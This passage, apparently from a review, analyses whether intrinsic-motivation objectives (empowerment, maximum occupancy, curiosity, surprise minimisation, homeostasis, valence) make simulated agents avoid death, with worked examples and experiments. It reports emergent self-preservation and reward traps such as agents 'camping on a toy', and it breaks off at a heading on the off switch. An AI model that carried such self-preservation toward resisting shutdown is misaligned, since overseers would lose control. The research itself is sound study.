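In a more extreme, theoretical example from the companion paper, Ji and colleagues describe an agent that can move in one step to any of K absorbing states, where it then stays for ever. Its starting state has γ log₂ K bits of empowerment. With 1,024 such states and γ = 0.99, that is 9.9 bits, all of which come from a single choice among states the agent can never leave. An agent seeking the highest total empowerment over time would stay at the start, if it could, and never make the choice.

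The information can also be high when the outcomes hardly differ. An agent that can place itself precisely at any of a million positions within a millimetre of some spot has almost 20 bits of empowerment. If its reward changes by at most one unit per metre, the best and worst skills differ by at most 2γε, where ε is the radius in metres, or about 0.002 units. Adding more positions within the same radius raises the information without limit but doesn't increase this bound. For a prey, these positions are effectively the same, and the pursuer catches it at any of them.

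Ji and colleagues ran into this problem. In one version of their four-legged robot, the classifier learnt to identify skills from tiny changes in the joints, so estimated empowerment was high even though the robot hardly moved. They reduced the problem by adding random noise to the classifier's input, so that skills counted as different only if they produced changes larger than the noise. Jung and colleagues had to tune the noise in their pendulum for a similar reason. In Crafter, where the inventory changes in whole units, the agents needed no added noise.

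Noise doesn't help if the agent controls the wrong things. The companion paper proves that skills can carry any amount of information and still be useless for a family of rewards that depend only on differences the skills don't affect. For example, a prey that can change colour in a thousand ways but can't move has almost 10 bits of one-step empowerment over its appearance, but none of them helps it escape a pursuer that hunts by smell.

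In a world with a finite number of states, if each state's reward is drawn independently from the same bell curve, an agent that can pick its best skill after seeing the rewards gains at least an amount proportional to the skills' information. Information therefore has some guaranteed value when nothing is known about the goal, but it doesn't reliably rank states by how much the agent gains on average. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can reach either of two states with certainty, which gives it 1 bit of information. In another, it can aim for any of three states and hits its target 77 per cent of the time, which gives it 0.57 bits. The second agent gains more on average because it has more rewards to choose from, yet an agent that maximises empowerment would prefer the first situation.

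## Maximising the variety of future action

Empowerment measures what an agent could do, so an agent can score highly while doing very little. The maximum occupancy principle, which drives the mouse in the first example, rewards an agent for actually varying its behaviour and for reaching states where it can keep varying it.

### The return and the best policy

When an agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues give it the reward

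−α ln π(a | s) − β ln p(s′ | s, a),

where the weights α > 0 and β ≥ 0 set how much rare actions and rare outcomes count. An action the agent always takes has a probability of 1 and earns nothing. An action it takes one time in nine earns α ln 9, or 2.20 if α is 1. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats instead of bits, and one nat is 1.44 bits.

The logarithm follows from three requirements: rarer steps must give more reward, the reward must change smoothly with the step's probability p, and the average reward for a two-step path must equal the sum of the averages for each step. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that only −k ln p, with k positive, meets all three. The third requirement lets the agent collect its reward step by step, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Empowerment can't work this way, because the information a sequence of actions carries isn't the sum of the information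 at each step.

Averaging the reward over actions and outcomes turns the logarithms into entropies. The value of a state then satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses it through the values of the states that can follow:

V(s) = αH(A | s) + β Σ π(a | s) H(S′ | s, a) + γ Σ π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Both entropies are zero for a dead agent, so V(dead) = γV(dead), which means V(dead) = 0. With a finite number of actions and states, no state can have a lower value.

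Most of the experiments set α to 1 and β to 0, so that only the variety of actions counts. The best policy is then

π*(a | s) = exp(γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)) / Z(s), with V*(s) = ln Z(s),

where Z(s) is the sum of the exponentials for all the available actions. The agent chooses at random but favours actions with more valuable futures. If every action leads to an equally good future, it chooses evenly. If only one action leads to food before its energy runs out, it takes that action almost every time.

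The values appear on both sides of these equations, so a program finds them by repetition. It can set every state's value to zero, then calculate new values from the old ones until they stop changing. If they start at zero, the values never fall, and with N actions they can't exceed ln N / (1 − γ). Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the process reaches the same final values from any starting values.

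### Counting paths in the corridor

The seven-cell corridor shows how this score differs from empowerment. Suppose the prey looks two steps ahead without discounting, the score counts only its actions, and it can't choose to walk into a wall. Nothing happens by chance, so the prey's value is the logarithm of the number of action sequences it could follow, with only one way to continue after death.

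With the prey at 4 and the pursuer at 1, the prey survives any of its three first moves and then has three further moves to choose from, so there are nine sequences and the value is ln 9. With the prey at 7 and the pursuer at 4, staying in the corner leaves two further moves and stepping out leaves three, so there are five sequences and the value is ln 5. If the pursuer starts at 5 instead, staying leaves two further moves, while stepping out is fatal and leaves one way to continue, so there are three sequences and the value is ln 3.

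| Prey and pursuer | Two-step occupancy value | Two-step empowerment | Six-step occupancy value | Six-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | ln 9 = 2.20 nats | 2 bits | ln 78 = 4.36 nats | 0 bits |
| 7 and 4 | ln 5 = 1.61 nats | 1 bit | ln 7 = 1.95 nats | 0 bits |
| 7 and 5 | ln 3 = 1.10 nats | 0 bits | ln 3 = 1.10 nats | 0 bits |

The doomed prey in the last row still has an occupancy value above zero, because it has choices to make before it dies. Empowerment depends only on where the prey ends up, so over six steps it is zero in every position. The occupancy values move further apart, because the longer horizon includes more of the time the prey is alive.

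However, a prey with a short horizon can miss the danger. With the prey at 4 and the pursuer at 1, each of the three first moves leads to three of the nine sequences, so a prey that looks two steps ahead is as likely to approach the pursuer as to run away. With a three-step horizon, it steps right, away from the pursuer, 43 per cent of the time and left 24 per cent, and with a six-step horizon, 56 and 13 per cent. The prey never settles on a single move, because every direction offers some variety.

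Sealing the prey in a single safe cell would still reduce its value to zero, because it would have only one action there, as if it were dead. An occupancy agent would prefer two steps of choice in the corner, followed by death, to a permanent refuge with no room to move. Empowerment had the same problem. If the refuge had two cells, the occupancy agent would have 64 sequences over six steps, compared with 7 in the corner, and would choose the refuge.

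### How often the agent takes a fatal action

The best policy gives every available action a probability above zero, even one certain to kill the agent. The doomed prey at 7, with the pursuer at 5, steps into the pursuer a third of the time. An agent with a survival reward would stay in the corner and live one step longer.

How much this matters depends on what the agent has to lose. Suppose it has eight safe actions and one fatal one, and the safe actions lead to states near the maximum value, ln 9 / (1 − γ). At γ = 0.5 that maximum is 2 ln 9. One step of discounting halves it, so each safe action has a weight of exp(ln 9), or 9, while the fatal action has a weight of exp(0), or 1. The agent kills itself with probability

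1 / (8 × 9 + 1) = 1/73.

An agent that faced this choice at every step would have roughly an even chance of lasting fifty steps. At γ = 0.9, the probability of choosing death at each step falls to about one in three billion. At γ = 0.99, it is one in a 96-digit number, so a far-sighted agent effectively never chooses certain death.

Small risks are a more realistic problem. The mouse experiment uses γ = 0.98, at which the largest possible value, discounted by one step, is 108 nats. A 1 per cent chance of death therefore lowers an action's value by about 1.1 nats. The agent takes such an action a third as often as an otherwise equal safe one, so the danger could soon become serious if these choices are common. With a 10 per cent chance of death, the agent almost never takes the action. Hunger and walls lower the mouse's actual values, so it should accept somewhat more risk than calculated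 here.

### Around the obstacle in both directions

The mouse's home is two squares by three. A small opening leads to the main arena, which is four squares by seven. An obstacle separates the left side of the arena from the right, but the mouse and the cat can pass above or below it. The food is in the arena's bottom-right corner.

A full reserve usually holds 15 units of energy, though the researchers tested sizes from 13 to 20. The mouse and the cat move at the same time. The cat chooses each move with a probability proportional to exp(2 cos θ), where θ is the angle between the move and the direction of the mouse. The cat is therefore about 55 times as likely to move straight towards the mouse as straight away from it, but it sometimes makes mistakes.

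The mouse often drew the cat out and then ran round the obstacle. The cat followed, which left the food unguarded. The mouse ran from a nearby cat when it had plenty of energy, but when its energy was low it headed for the food even at the risk of being caught. It sought food only because starving would leave it unable to act.

For comparison, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained a mouse on a survival reward of 1 for each step alive and 0 after death. Such an agent normally takes the action it values most. To make it less predictable, they had it sometimes act at random, and adjusted how often until its average lifespan matched that of the occupancy mouse. With a reserve of 15 units, it acted at random on 6 per cent of steps.

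They then counted complete trips round the obstacle in 70 episodes of 500 steps for each reserve size. The survival mouse went clockwise on up to 90 per cent of its trips, while the occupancy mouse used both directions about equally. The survival mouse spent more time near the food. Both mice fled, hid and ate, but the occupancy mouse's route would be harder for an observer to predict.

Because the two mice had matched lifetimes, the experiment compares their variety fairly but can't show which survives better. The survival mouse had to be given random actions to match the lifetimes, which suggests that it would otherwise have lived longer and that the occupancy mouse gave up some safety for variety. Random single steps also do little to vary a route, since the mouse usually returns to its preferred direction on the next step. A survival mouse that chose at random between whole routes of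 similar safety might circle both ways too. Unpredictable routes might help a mouse survive against a predator that learns, but the experiment didn't test this because the cat followed a fixed rule.

### Food, poles and four legs

Another experiment had no cat, so starvation was the only threat. The agents lived in four connected rooms, each with food in one corner. The occupancy agent built up its energy and then explored all four rooms. An agent with a survival reward, plus a tiny bonus for reaching food, stayed near one food source most of the time, even though it chose a random action on 45 per cent of its steps. An agent that moved entirely at random starved before it had seen much. With a smaller energy reserve, the occupancy agent ate more often, although its reward hadn't changed.

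Another test of the principle used a pole hinged to a moving cart. The system entered an absorbing state if the pole leaned more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the end of its track. An agent with a survival reward held the pole nearly upright, far from every fatal state. The occupancy agent also avoided the limits, but it swung the pole from side to side and moved the cart across much of the track, so a small disturbance would be more dangerous.

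In these three experiments, the agent had an exact model of its world, but a simulated four-legged robot had to learn from experience. It used soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that normally adds a reward for varied actions to the reward for a task. The researchers set the task reward to zero. The robot's life ended if its body sank too low or rose too high. It learnt to stay upright and walk, and sometimes jumped or spun. Robots with a survival reward, again made to take some random actions so that their lifetimes matched, spent long periods almost on the spot.

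In a second version, the robot also had to find food before its energy ran out. The occupancy robot went more or less directly to the food, reached it faster than the survival robots did, and wandered widely afterwards. But the researchers trained only five survival robots and excluded one from the analysis because it often failed to find the food. The difference in speed is therefore weak evidence about survival rewards in general, but the experiment shows that an agent can learn to protect itself under the occupancy objective without an exact model.

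These agents were rewarded only for the variety of their actions. Raising β above zero also rewards unpredictable outcomes, which can make survival less likely. In one test, the cart's motor failed at random on the right half of the track. With β at zero, the agent avoided that half. As β increased, it spent more time there, and for some settings its life expectancy fell significantly. In the four rooms, an agent with β above zero could also be drawn to a room where its actions had random results. A longer horizon made the room less attractive because the agent couldn't reliably reach food from there.

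Rewarding unpredictable outcomes can also benefit another creature. In one simulation, an agent shared an enclosure with a randomly moving pet and could open or close a fence that confined the pet. With β at zero, the fence was open about half the time, because opening and closing it gave the agent an extra action. With β at 1, the agent almost always left it open, because a free pet made the next state harder to predict. The researchers call this a basic form of altruism. But the objective doesn't include the pet's interests, so an agent with the same reward might just as easily release something dangerous.

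### Empowerment and expected free energy

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues ran empowered agents in the four rooms and on the cart. In the four rooms, an agent with a five-step horizon stayed near the middle of a room and went to the food when its energy ran low. On the cart, the agent held the pole close to upright, much like the agent with a survival reward. Empowerment led both agents to a few well-placed states and kept them there, while the occupancy agents passed through such states and moved on.

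Part of this contrast comes from how the agents choose. An empowered agent always takes the action with the best score, so it behaves predictably unless two actions tie, while the occupancy agent's policy is random by design. The occupancy agent in the four rooms also looked further ahead. It used γ = 0.99, which gives some weight to events a hundred steps away, while the empowered agent looked five steps beyond its next state. The two objectives produce different behaviour, but no experiment put an empowered mouse in the arena with the cat, so the results don't show which objective is safer in a chase.

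The objectives become more similar if β is negative, because the agent then seeks varied actions with predictable results, which is roughly what empowerment measures. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues mention a negative β but don't test it. The proof that every living state is worth at least as much as death would also no longer hold, since an agent in a very noisy place could lose more from unpredictable outcomes than it gained from varied actions.

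The third objective in their comparison comes from active inference, a theory that treats behaviour as an attempt to make the world match the agent's preferred states. The agent minimises its expected free energy, which in this experiment measured how far the states it expected to visit differed from the ones it preferred. Its behaviour varied much less than the occupancy agent's. The researchers also prove that an active inference agent that prefers all living states equally behaves exactly like an agent given a survival reward of 1 per step alive, provided the world has no randomness and the future is endless and discounted.

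*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) disputes the claim that active inference makes behaviour predictable. In a fuller version of the theory, the agent also keeps its choice of policy as varied as its preferences allow. The simulated agents could also see the whole state of their world, so they had no reason to gather information, and information-gathering is one of the main behaviours the theory is supposed to explain. These objections weaken the comparison as a test of active inference, but they don't affect the proof about the special case.

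### An earlier proposal from physics

The idea of moving towards a wide range of futures had already appeared in physics. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, considered all the paths a system might follow over a time τ from its present state. They defined its causal path entropy, S, as the entropy of those paths, and proposed a force that pushes the system towards states where S is higher:

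F = T ∇S.

The gradient ∇S points in the direction in which S rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the force. The paths come from random disturbances, such as heat jostling a particle, whereas an occupancy agent chooses how random its own actions are.

In simulations, this force moved a particle to the centre of a box and made a cart swing a hanging pole upright and keep it there. It also made a disc too large to enter a tube knock a smaller disc into it, freeing a third disc stuck inside. In another simulation, two discs in separate compartments pulled together on a string to bring an object within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer compare the last two examples to tests of tool use and cooperation in animals. Nothing in these simulations could die, so they are relevant to the value of keeping options open but not directly to self-preservation.

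Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argues that the force should be zero in the simpler examples. If each random disturbance depends only on the present state, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropy added at each step. For example, a particle that gets a random kick to the left or right every second can follow 1,024 equally likely paths over ten kicks, which gives 10 bits of entropy. If the kicks are the same everywhere, the entropy is the same wherever the particle starts, so the entropy gradient is zero and there is no force.

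The walls of the box don't reduce the variety of paths if the particle bounces off them elastically, as Kappen says it does in all the examples, because each bouncing path is a mirror image of the path the particle would have followed without the wall. If time is continuous instead of divided into steps, the path entropy becomes infinite. A version that compares the paths with those of a reference system would be finite, but Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify one.

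Kappen allows that the tool and cooperation examples might work for another reason, perhaps that the calculation leaves out part of the system's state. He didn't rerun the simulations, so his comment doesn't explain what swung the pole up. But he says the force wouldn't vanish if the walls absorbed the particle. A path that hits such a wall can't vary any further, so paths starting near it have less entropy than paths starting far away, and the resulting behaviour would come entirely from the walls.

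Absorbing states have the same role in the maximum occupancy principle. In open space, where the agent always has the same actions and can't die, every state has the same value and the agent wanders at random. In these experiments, the cat, the risk of starvation and the fatal angles of the pole make some states worth more than others, and these dangers produced much of the behaviour that looks purposeful.

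### Does death lower entropy?

Kiefer raises a deeper objection to the claim that an agent will survive in order to maximise entropy. A living body is highly organised, and death raises physical entropy by breaking down the boundary between the body and its surroundings. An agent that only wanted to maximise entropy should therefore find death attractive. The simulated mouse avoids death only because the designers represented it as a state in which nothing ever changes.

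The best reply is that, when β is zero, the mouse maximises only the entropy of its actions. A decaying body may pass through many arrangements, but the mouse doesn't choose between them, so they add nothing to its score. When β is above zero, the objective also counts how unpredictable the next state is, not how disordered the present state is. If the program records only that the mouse is dead, the next state is certain.

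The objection still applies to an agent that values unpredictable outcomes and represents its own decay in detail. Suppose a dead mouse's body changes at random into one of 20 equally likely arrangements at each step. If β is 1, this decay is worth ln 20, or 3.00 nats, per step. A living mouse in an otherwise predictable world can get at most ln 9, or 2.20 nats, from its nine actions, so it would do better to die. If β is 0.5, decay is worth only 1.50 nats, and a mouse with enough freedom to move would prefer to live.

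The reply also accepts Kiefer's main point that survival requires a prior division between the agent and its environment. Someone has to decide which events count as the agent's actions and that a dead agent has none. Empowerment relies on a similar division, but it is less sensitive to whether a dead agent is given actions. If a dead player can still press nine buttons, none of which does anything, its empowerment is zero. Under the maximum occupancy principle with β at zero, the same player could earn the highest possible score, ln 9 per step, by pressing the buttons at random for ever, because no walls or hunger would restrict its choices.

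In the multi-player game described earlier, the software turned all of a dead player's actions into "do nothing". An occupancy agent would avoid death there only if its program counted all these actions as one. The same problem arises with living agents, because the objective counts every action on the designer's list, even when several have the same effect. Jung and colleagues' agent with ninety-nine duplicate actions would get a high occupancy score, although its empowerment is only 1 bit.

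Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe a small change to the objective that removes the survival instinct altogether. Many algorithms reward an agent for staying close to a default policy, such as choosing evenly among the available actions. The reward for doing so is

H(A | s) − ln N(s),

where N(s) is the number of actions available in s. An agent that chooses evenly gets zero in every state. A dead agent, with one action, also gets ln 1 − ln 1, which is zero. Life and death are now equally good, so the agent wanders at random, and in the four rooms it soon died. Avoiding death therefore depends on counting the available actions in absolute terms, and a general preference for random behaviour isn't enough.

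### When entropy is negative

The proof that death is the worst outcome covers agents with a finite list of actions. The four-legged robot doesn't have one, because each motor can apply any force within a range. The entropy of a continuous quantity uses a probability density instead of separate probabilities:

h = −∫ p(a) ln p(a) da.

A density can be greater than 1, so this entropy can be negative. If a motor's force is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width w, the entropy is ln w. A range from −1 to 1 gives ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while a range from −0.4 to 0.4 gives ln 0.8, or −0.22 nats. Similarly, in Kappen's formula for random disturbances, the entropy of a bell curve is negative when its standard deviation is less than about 0.24.

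An agent whose actions have negative entropy for most of its life can raise its return by dying if death is still worth zero, just as an agent with negative rewards can. A few steps of negative entropy don't make dying better if enough positive entropy follows. The robot learned to stay alive, and in one set of tests it survived for nearly all of each 1,000-step episode, but the proof doesn't explain why.

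The sign of the entropy also depends on the units. If the designer measures the same force in units a tenth as large, the range from −0.4 to 0.4 becomes −4 to 4, and its entropy rises from −0.22 to 2.08 nats. The robot can make the same movements as before, but each step it survives is now worth ln 10, or 2.30 nats, more. For an agent with one motor, this has the same effect on the best policy as adding a survival reward of 2.30 per step, so a designer who chose the units for this purpose would be rewarding the agent for staying alive.

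## Which other intrinsic motives protect an agent

Empowerment and maximum occupancy keep an agent away from death because a dead agent scores zero, which under the right conditions is the lowest possible score. Other intrinsic rewards also assign a value to death, though often the designer hasn't considered it. That value can be the lowest or the highest available, depending on the reward and on what the program does after the agent dies.

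### Curiosity and the dull restart

A curious agent predicts its next observation and earns a reward when the prediction fails:

r = −log p(next observation | present observation, action).

In practice, Burda and colleagues used the squared prediction error as the reward, which can't be negative. A permanently dead agent sees the same thing at every step, so it soon predicts it perfectly and gets no more reward. Curiosity should therefore protect an agent from permanent death, but only once the agent has learnt what dying looks like. Until then, dying brings a large reward because the agent has never predicted it before.

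Death in the video games wasn't permanent, and the curious agents avoided it because the restart was dull. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the pattern of bricks gets harder to predict as they disappear, and losing the last life brings back the neat rows the agent has seen many times. An agent given one point per step alive can also score well in Breakout, so the researchers hid the end of each episode from the curious agents.

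A dull restart costs the agent only time. Suppose the part of the game it is exploring pays 1 point per step, the opening pays nothing, and the agent needs 100 steps to get back. Dying then costs

(1 − γ¹⁰⁰) / (1 − γ),

which is 63 points at γ = 0.99 and 95 at γ = 0.999. However far ahead the agent looks, the cost never exceeds 100 points. A permanent death would cost 100 points at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. A longer horizon usually makes an agent more careful, but here the loss shrinks from 63 per cent of its future reward to less than 10.

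Dying becomes attractive when it brings more reward than the agent loses by restarting. An ordinary death scene wouldn't bring that much reward for long, because the agent learns to predict it. A random restart might, because, as Burda and colleagues point out, even a perfect model can't predict a random event, so the average reward for it stays equal to its entropy. An agent that reappears in any of 1,000 places with equal probability would receive a reward of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, every time it died. If it could already predict the rest of its world, and so received no reward there, it would do best to die as often as possible. Mohamed and Rezende's prey also reappeared at random after capture, so a curious prey might well have run towards the predator.

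Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, changed the prediction problem so that the agent would not be drawn to events merely because they were random. A network with fixed, random settings turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce the list. The second network's error, which serves as the reward, is large for unfamiliar observations, but the list it must predict is fully determined by the observation. Rare events still produced large rewards in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game full of traps, where the reward jumped when the agent lost a life and when it narrowly escaped an enemy. The agent also kept returning to dangerous objects, a behavior the researchers call "dancing with skulls", probably because such situations had been rare for it.

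"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" argues that an agent's curiosity rewards should keep counting after a game over. In its example, a player called Alice attempts a difficult manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. If she fails, she only has to play the opening again, but if a game over wiped out all her future reward, she might never try. In tests where curiosity was the only reward, agents that counted rewards beyond a game over explored more rooms than agents that didn't. The researchers still stopped counting the game's own points at a game over, because otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, get itself killed and repeat.

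That arrangement suits a game, but it also trains the agent to treat death as a delay. The evidence that curious agents avoid dying is also fairly informal. Burda and colleagues report seeing it in practice, but their main measure was the game score. With one way of processing the images, curious agents outscored random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games, but an agent can sometimes score well without surviving long.

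### Surprise and the quiet room

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, reward the opposite of curiosity. At each step, the agent earns

r = log p(s),

where p(s) is the probability that a model gives to the new state s. The model learns only from states the agent has visited in the current episode, and updates after every step. The agent also observes the model's current settings and the time, so it can learn to accept some surprise now in order to make later states familiar.

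The researchers tested surprise minimisation in worlds that change regardless of what the agent does. In two scenes from the shooting game Doom, enemies throw fireballs at the agent. It learnt to dodge them without any reward for its health, while agents rewarded for novelty got worse as training went on. In Tetris, the surprise-minimising agent reached near-perfect play with no deaths, matching an agent that lost a point whenever it died. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learnt to brace itself at the edge, while the novelty-seeking agents jumped off. These results average six training runs for the games and twelve for the humanoid, so they are more reliable than most of the evidence from empowered agents in a chase.

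In one test, enemies chase the agent through a house. It can escape to a room they can't enter, but the doors on the way move between episodes, and searching for them raises surprise at first. An agent that only minimised surprise didn't explore enough to find the room. When Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for rarely visited states, the agent found it, accepting more surprise early on in exchange for less later. Once the bonus had helped the agent find the room, surprise minimisation gave it a reason to stay.

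This protection is fragile because the reward, log p(s), is never positive when the set of states is finite. If a program ended the episode at death and counted zero reward afterwards, dying would be the best option, as it would for any agent with only negative rewards. Berseth and colleagues counted deaths per episode in Tetris, which suggests that play continued after each death.

Making death an absorbing state that the agent keeps observing doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent has divided 100 steps evenly among ten living states. Its model counts visits and adds one imaginary visit to each of the eleven states, including death, so that none has a probability of zero. Each living state then has a probability of about 10 per cent and gives a reward of −2.3 nats. The first step of death has a probability of 1 in 111 and gives −4.7 nats. But a dead agent revisits the same state at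 every step. By the thirteenth step, death is more probable than any living state, and its reward keeps rising towards zero, the highest possible.

A surprise-minimising agent that must keep moving among ten living states avoids death if it looks ten steps ahead, but prefers death if it looks a hundred steps ahead. If it could stay in one quiet living state, it would have no reason to prefer death, because staying there would score just as well. The danger is therefore greatest where attackers constantly disturb the agent, which is also where surprise minimisation produces its most useful behaviour.

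Another problem is that an agent that minimises surprise can settle in a place where nothing happens and do nothing. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that their method may find such trivial solutions in static worlds. To identify such worlds, they compared the variety of states visited by surprise-minimising, novelty-seeking and random agents. By this measure, Space Invaders was unstable enough to require effort, but Berzerk wasn't. They expected their method to perform poorly on most Atari games.

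A surprise-minimising mouse could stay in its quiet home until it starved, unless growing hunger led to unfamiliar states. A designer could prevent this by giving the model examples in advance. Berseth and colleagues did this for a simulated walker, using recorded walks, and it learnt faster and fell less often. A mouse whose model began with records of well-fed mice would find starvation surprising, but the designer would then have put survival into the objective. Active inference also depends on the designer's choices. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), an agent minimising expected free energy could score near-starvation above a full reserve if death carried no penalty, but it survived and explored when the penalty was moderate.

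### Keeping the body in range

Homeostatic objectives reward an agent for keeping internal variables, such as energy or temperature, close to a target. For one variable, the reward could be

r = −|e − e*|,

where e is the present level and e* the target. Animals regulate their bodies in roughly this way, so the objective looks natural. It also names a condition of survival directly. By the definition of emergence used for the other agents, avoiding starvation doesn't count as emergent here, because the reward contains a proxy for staying alive.

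How the program treats death still matters. Suppose a mouse's target is a full reserve of 15 units and it is usually 5 units short. At γ = 0.99, an endless life is worth −500. If the reward stops at death, dying is worth zero, so the mouse does best to die at once. If the program sets a dead mouse's energy to zero and keeps counting, death is worth −1,500, so the mouse does better to live. But if a cat kills a well-fed mouse and the program freezes its energy at 15, the mouse gets a perfect score forever. The objective therefore protects the mouse only from deaths that show up in the variables it measures.

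Adding variables extends the protection but requires the designer to make more decisions. *On Reward Function for Survival* describes earlier work in which George Konidaris and Andrew Barto had an agent balance several nutrients by adjusting its reward to its bodily state.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* defines homeostasis more broadly, as a drive to keep the risk of entering terminal states as low as possible. It defines an agent's health as its chance of avoiding those states over some time horizon, and calls an agent mortal only if no outside reset can rescue it from them, which excludes most simulated agents. Survival is the goal under these definitions, and the paper proposes empowerment as a way to reach it, since an agent with more control over its surroundings should have more ways to escape danger.

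The paper claims this only as a tendency. A prey maximising two-step empowerment would choose a corner where it will soon die over a sealed cell where it would live, so maximising empowerment can conflict with survival. The paper's multi-agent evidence also suggests that homeostatic agents protect only what their variables cover. In one experiment it cites, agents that could see a partner's bodily needs helped only when the partner's deviation from its target became part of their own drive.

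### Valence in place of reward

Ringstrom (2022), in *Reward is not Necessary*, combines a body with empowerment and drops the reward signal. His Self-Preserving Agent has an internal physiology that can become stuck in an absorbing state if the agent doesn't carry out the right tasks. Hunger is the obvious case. The agent chooses among complete policies, such as a whole trip to the food, in three steps:

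1. For each policy, calculate where and when the agent would finish. An ordinary Bellman equation gives the value of a state, but Ringstrom's version gives a map from the starting state and time to the final ones.
2. Use the map to forecast what the trip will do to the agent's internal variables.
3. Compare the agent's empowerment before and after. The difference is the valence of the policy:

valence = E(after) − E(before).

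The agent then picks the sequence of policies with the largest gain. Suppose a hungry mouse has 3 bits of empowerment. If a trip to get food would leave it with 5 bits, the trip has a valence of +2. If staying at home would end in starvation, which leaves 0 bits, that choice has a valence of −3.

A dead agent has no empowerment, so this agent avoids death for the same reason as any other empowered agent. E(before) is the same for every option, so ranking policies by valence gives the same order as ranking them by E(after). When valence is summed over a sequence of trips, the intermediate values cancel, leaving only the first and last. The greedy agents in the block world could miss a good refuge because their empowerment fell at first on the way there. An agent that scores whole journeys can accept this temporary drop, provided its forecast includes the chance of dying on the way.

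Representing the body as a set of states also avoids a problem with adding up rewards. A forum post on the paper *Reward is not necessary* quotes a passage about a video game character that can carry at most 999 coins. A standard reward for wealth would keep growing past that limit, while a state variable would stop there. Similarly, once the mouse is full, another meal doesn't change its state and so adds no empowerment, but a mouse rewarded for each meal would have a reason to keep eating.

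*Reward is not necessary* treats Ringstrom's agent as evidence that an agent can be more than an expected-utility maximiser. One commenter objected that reward and utility are different concepts, so an agent can do without reward and still maximise utility. The reply was that no quantity added up over a lifetime could represent an agent that always seeks empowerment. That is a reasonable point about adding up, but the agent still ranks its options by a number, and for survival it matters only that death has the lowest one.

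Ringstrom presents the agent as a proof of principle, and the deaths it anticipates have internal causes. To anticipate being caught by a pursuer, the agent would also have to forecast the pursuer's behavior, including its responses to the agent's moves. In *Why Open-Ended Agency Should be Formalized on Hierarchical Empowerment-Gain Maximization*, Ringstrom later proposed the same kind of objective as a source of goals for agents that learn throughout their lives.

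### The private niche

An agent that seeks control can find one thing it controls well and never leave it. Belikov (2026) calls this "camping on a toy" in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*. He compares it to addictive computer games and gives the example of an agent that keeps flipping a switch with many settings. Rewards based on information have similar traps. An agent rewarded for the information it gains about the world from each observation can roll a fair die forever and earn ln 6 nats per throw. When Burda and colleagues put a randomly changing television in a maze, their curious agents took much longer to learn the way to the goal.

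An agent that stays in a private niche can starve even if it avoids every loss of control it can foresee. Suppose it has a panel with 1,024 settings, which gives it 10 bits of empowerment, and food is ten steps away. If it looks only five steps ahead, hunger doesn't lower its score until it is five steps from starving, and by then it can't reach the food.

Belikov doubts that a better reward can solve this, and proposes changing the world instead. Every action uses energy, and an agent with little energy moves weakly and unpredictably. If a is the intended action and e the energy level, the actual movement is

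m(e) × a + σ(e) × ε,

where m falls and σ rises as energy runs down, and ε is random noise drawn from a bell curve. His suggested formulas make m equal to e, down to some minimum, and σ equal to −ln(e/e_max), up to some maximum. Food restores energy but brings no reward.

The formula that Shah and colleagues use for one action and one observation gives 3.33 bits of empowerment at full energy, but only 0.30 bits at half energy, where m is 0.5 and σ is 0.69. These figures assume a maximum energy of 1, intended actions with a variance of 1 and sensor noise with a variance of 0.01. The drop would act like hunger, giving the agent at the panel a reason to leave for food long before starvation came within five steps.

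But this lets energy directly affect the score, much like the rule that weakened Guckelsberger and colleagues' companion as its health fell. An agent that ate under these formulas might be protecting its present control without foreseeing death. A useful check in Belikov's plan is to turn off energy's effect on actions and see whether the behaviour changes.

Other agents could also force an agent out of its niche by disturbing its toy, competing for it or changing the surroundings until the old trick stops working. Belikov expects this to fail if the others are too predictable, or if the agents divide the territory so that each has its own toy. An agent can even use another agent as its toy. If B always gives the same reply to a given message, A can choose messages at random and completely control what it hears next. Both agents can score highly this way without doing anything useful.

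He proposes to test these ideas in a world of predators and prey, with a controllable toy in some versions and a source of noise in others. He would also compare prey that try to escape with food that stays still, because a predator might follow prey for reasons unrelated to eating. The proposal has no results so far, so the claim that hunger and rivals overcome the trap is still a hypothesis.

### What each motive needs

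Agents that preserve their options avoid death, and other intrinsic motives can also lead agents to avoid it, but these depend on different features of the world. If death is permanent, curiosity protects an agent more strongly, while surprise minimisation can lead it towards death. An agent with any of these motives also needs a model that includes the danger and a planning horizon long enough to reach it, though the horizon can also be too long.

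| Motive | Must death be absorbing? | What the agent's model must contain | What the horizon must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Yes, for reliable avoidance; a restart gives control back | That actions have no effect after death | The loss of control, but some outcomes the agent can still influence |
| Maximum occupancy | Yes, with only one action left | That death ends the choice of actions | The choices lost by dying; longer is usually safer |
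| Curiosity | No; a dull restart is enough | That what follows death is predictable | The dull period after death; looking far beyond a restart makes it matter less |
| Surprise minimisation | No; permanent death can become attractive | That death leads to unfamiliar states | The surprise that follows death, but not a long, familiar period afterwards |
| Homeostasis | Only if the dead state keeps a bad score | How each danger affects the measured variables | The harm to those variables |
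| Valence | Yes, with no empowerment left | How each policy changes the body, and any outside threat | The end of the chosen sequence of policies |
| Expected free energy | Yes, with a high enough cost | That death is far from the preferred states | The cost of the terminal state |

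## Survival as a means to most goals, and the off switch

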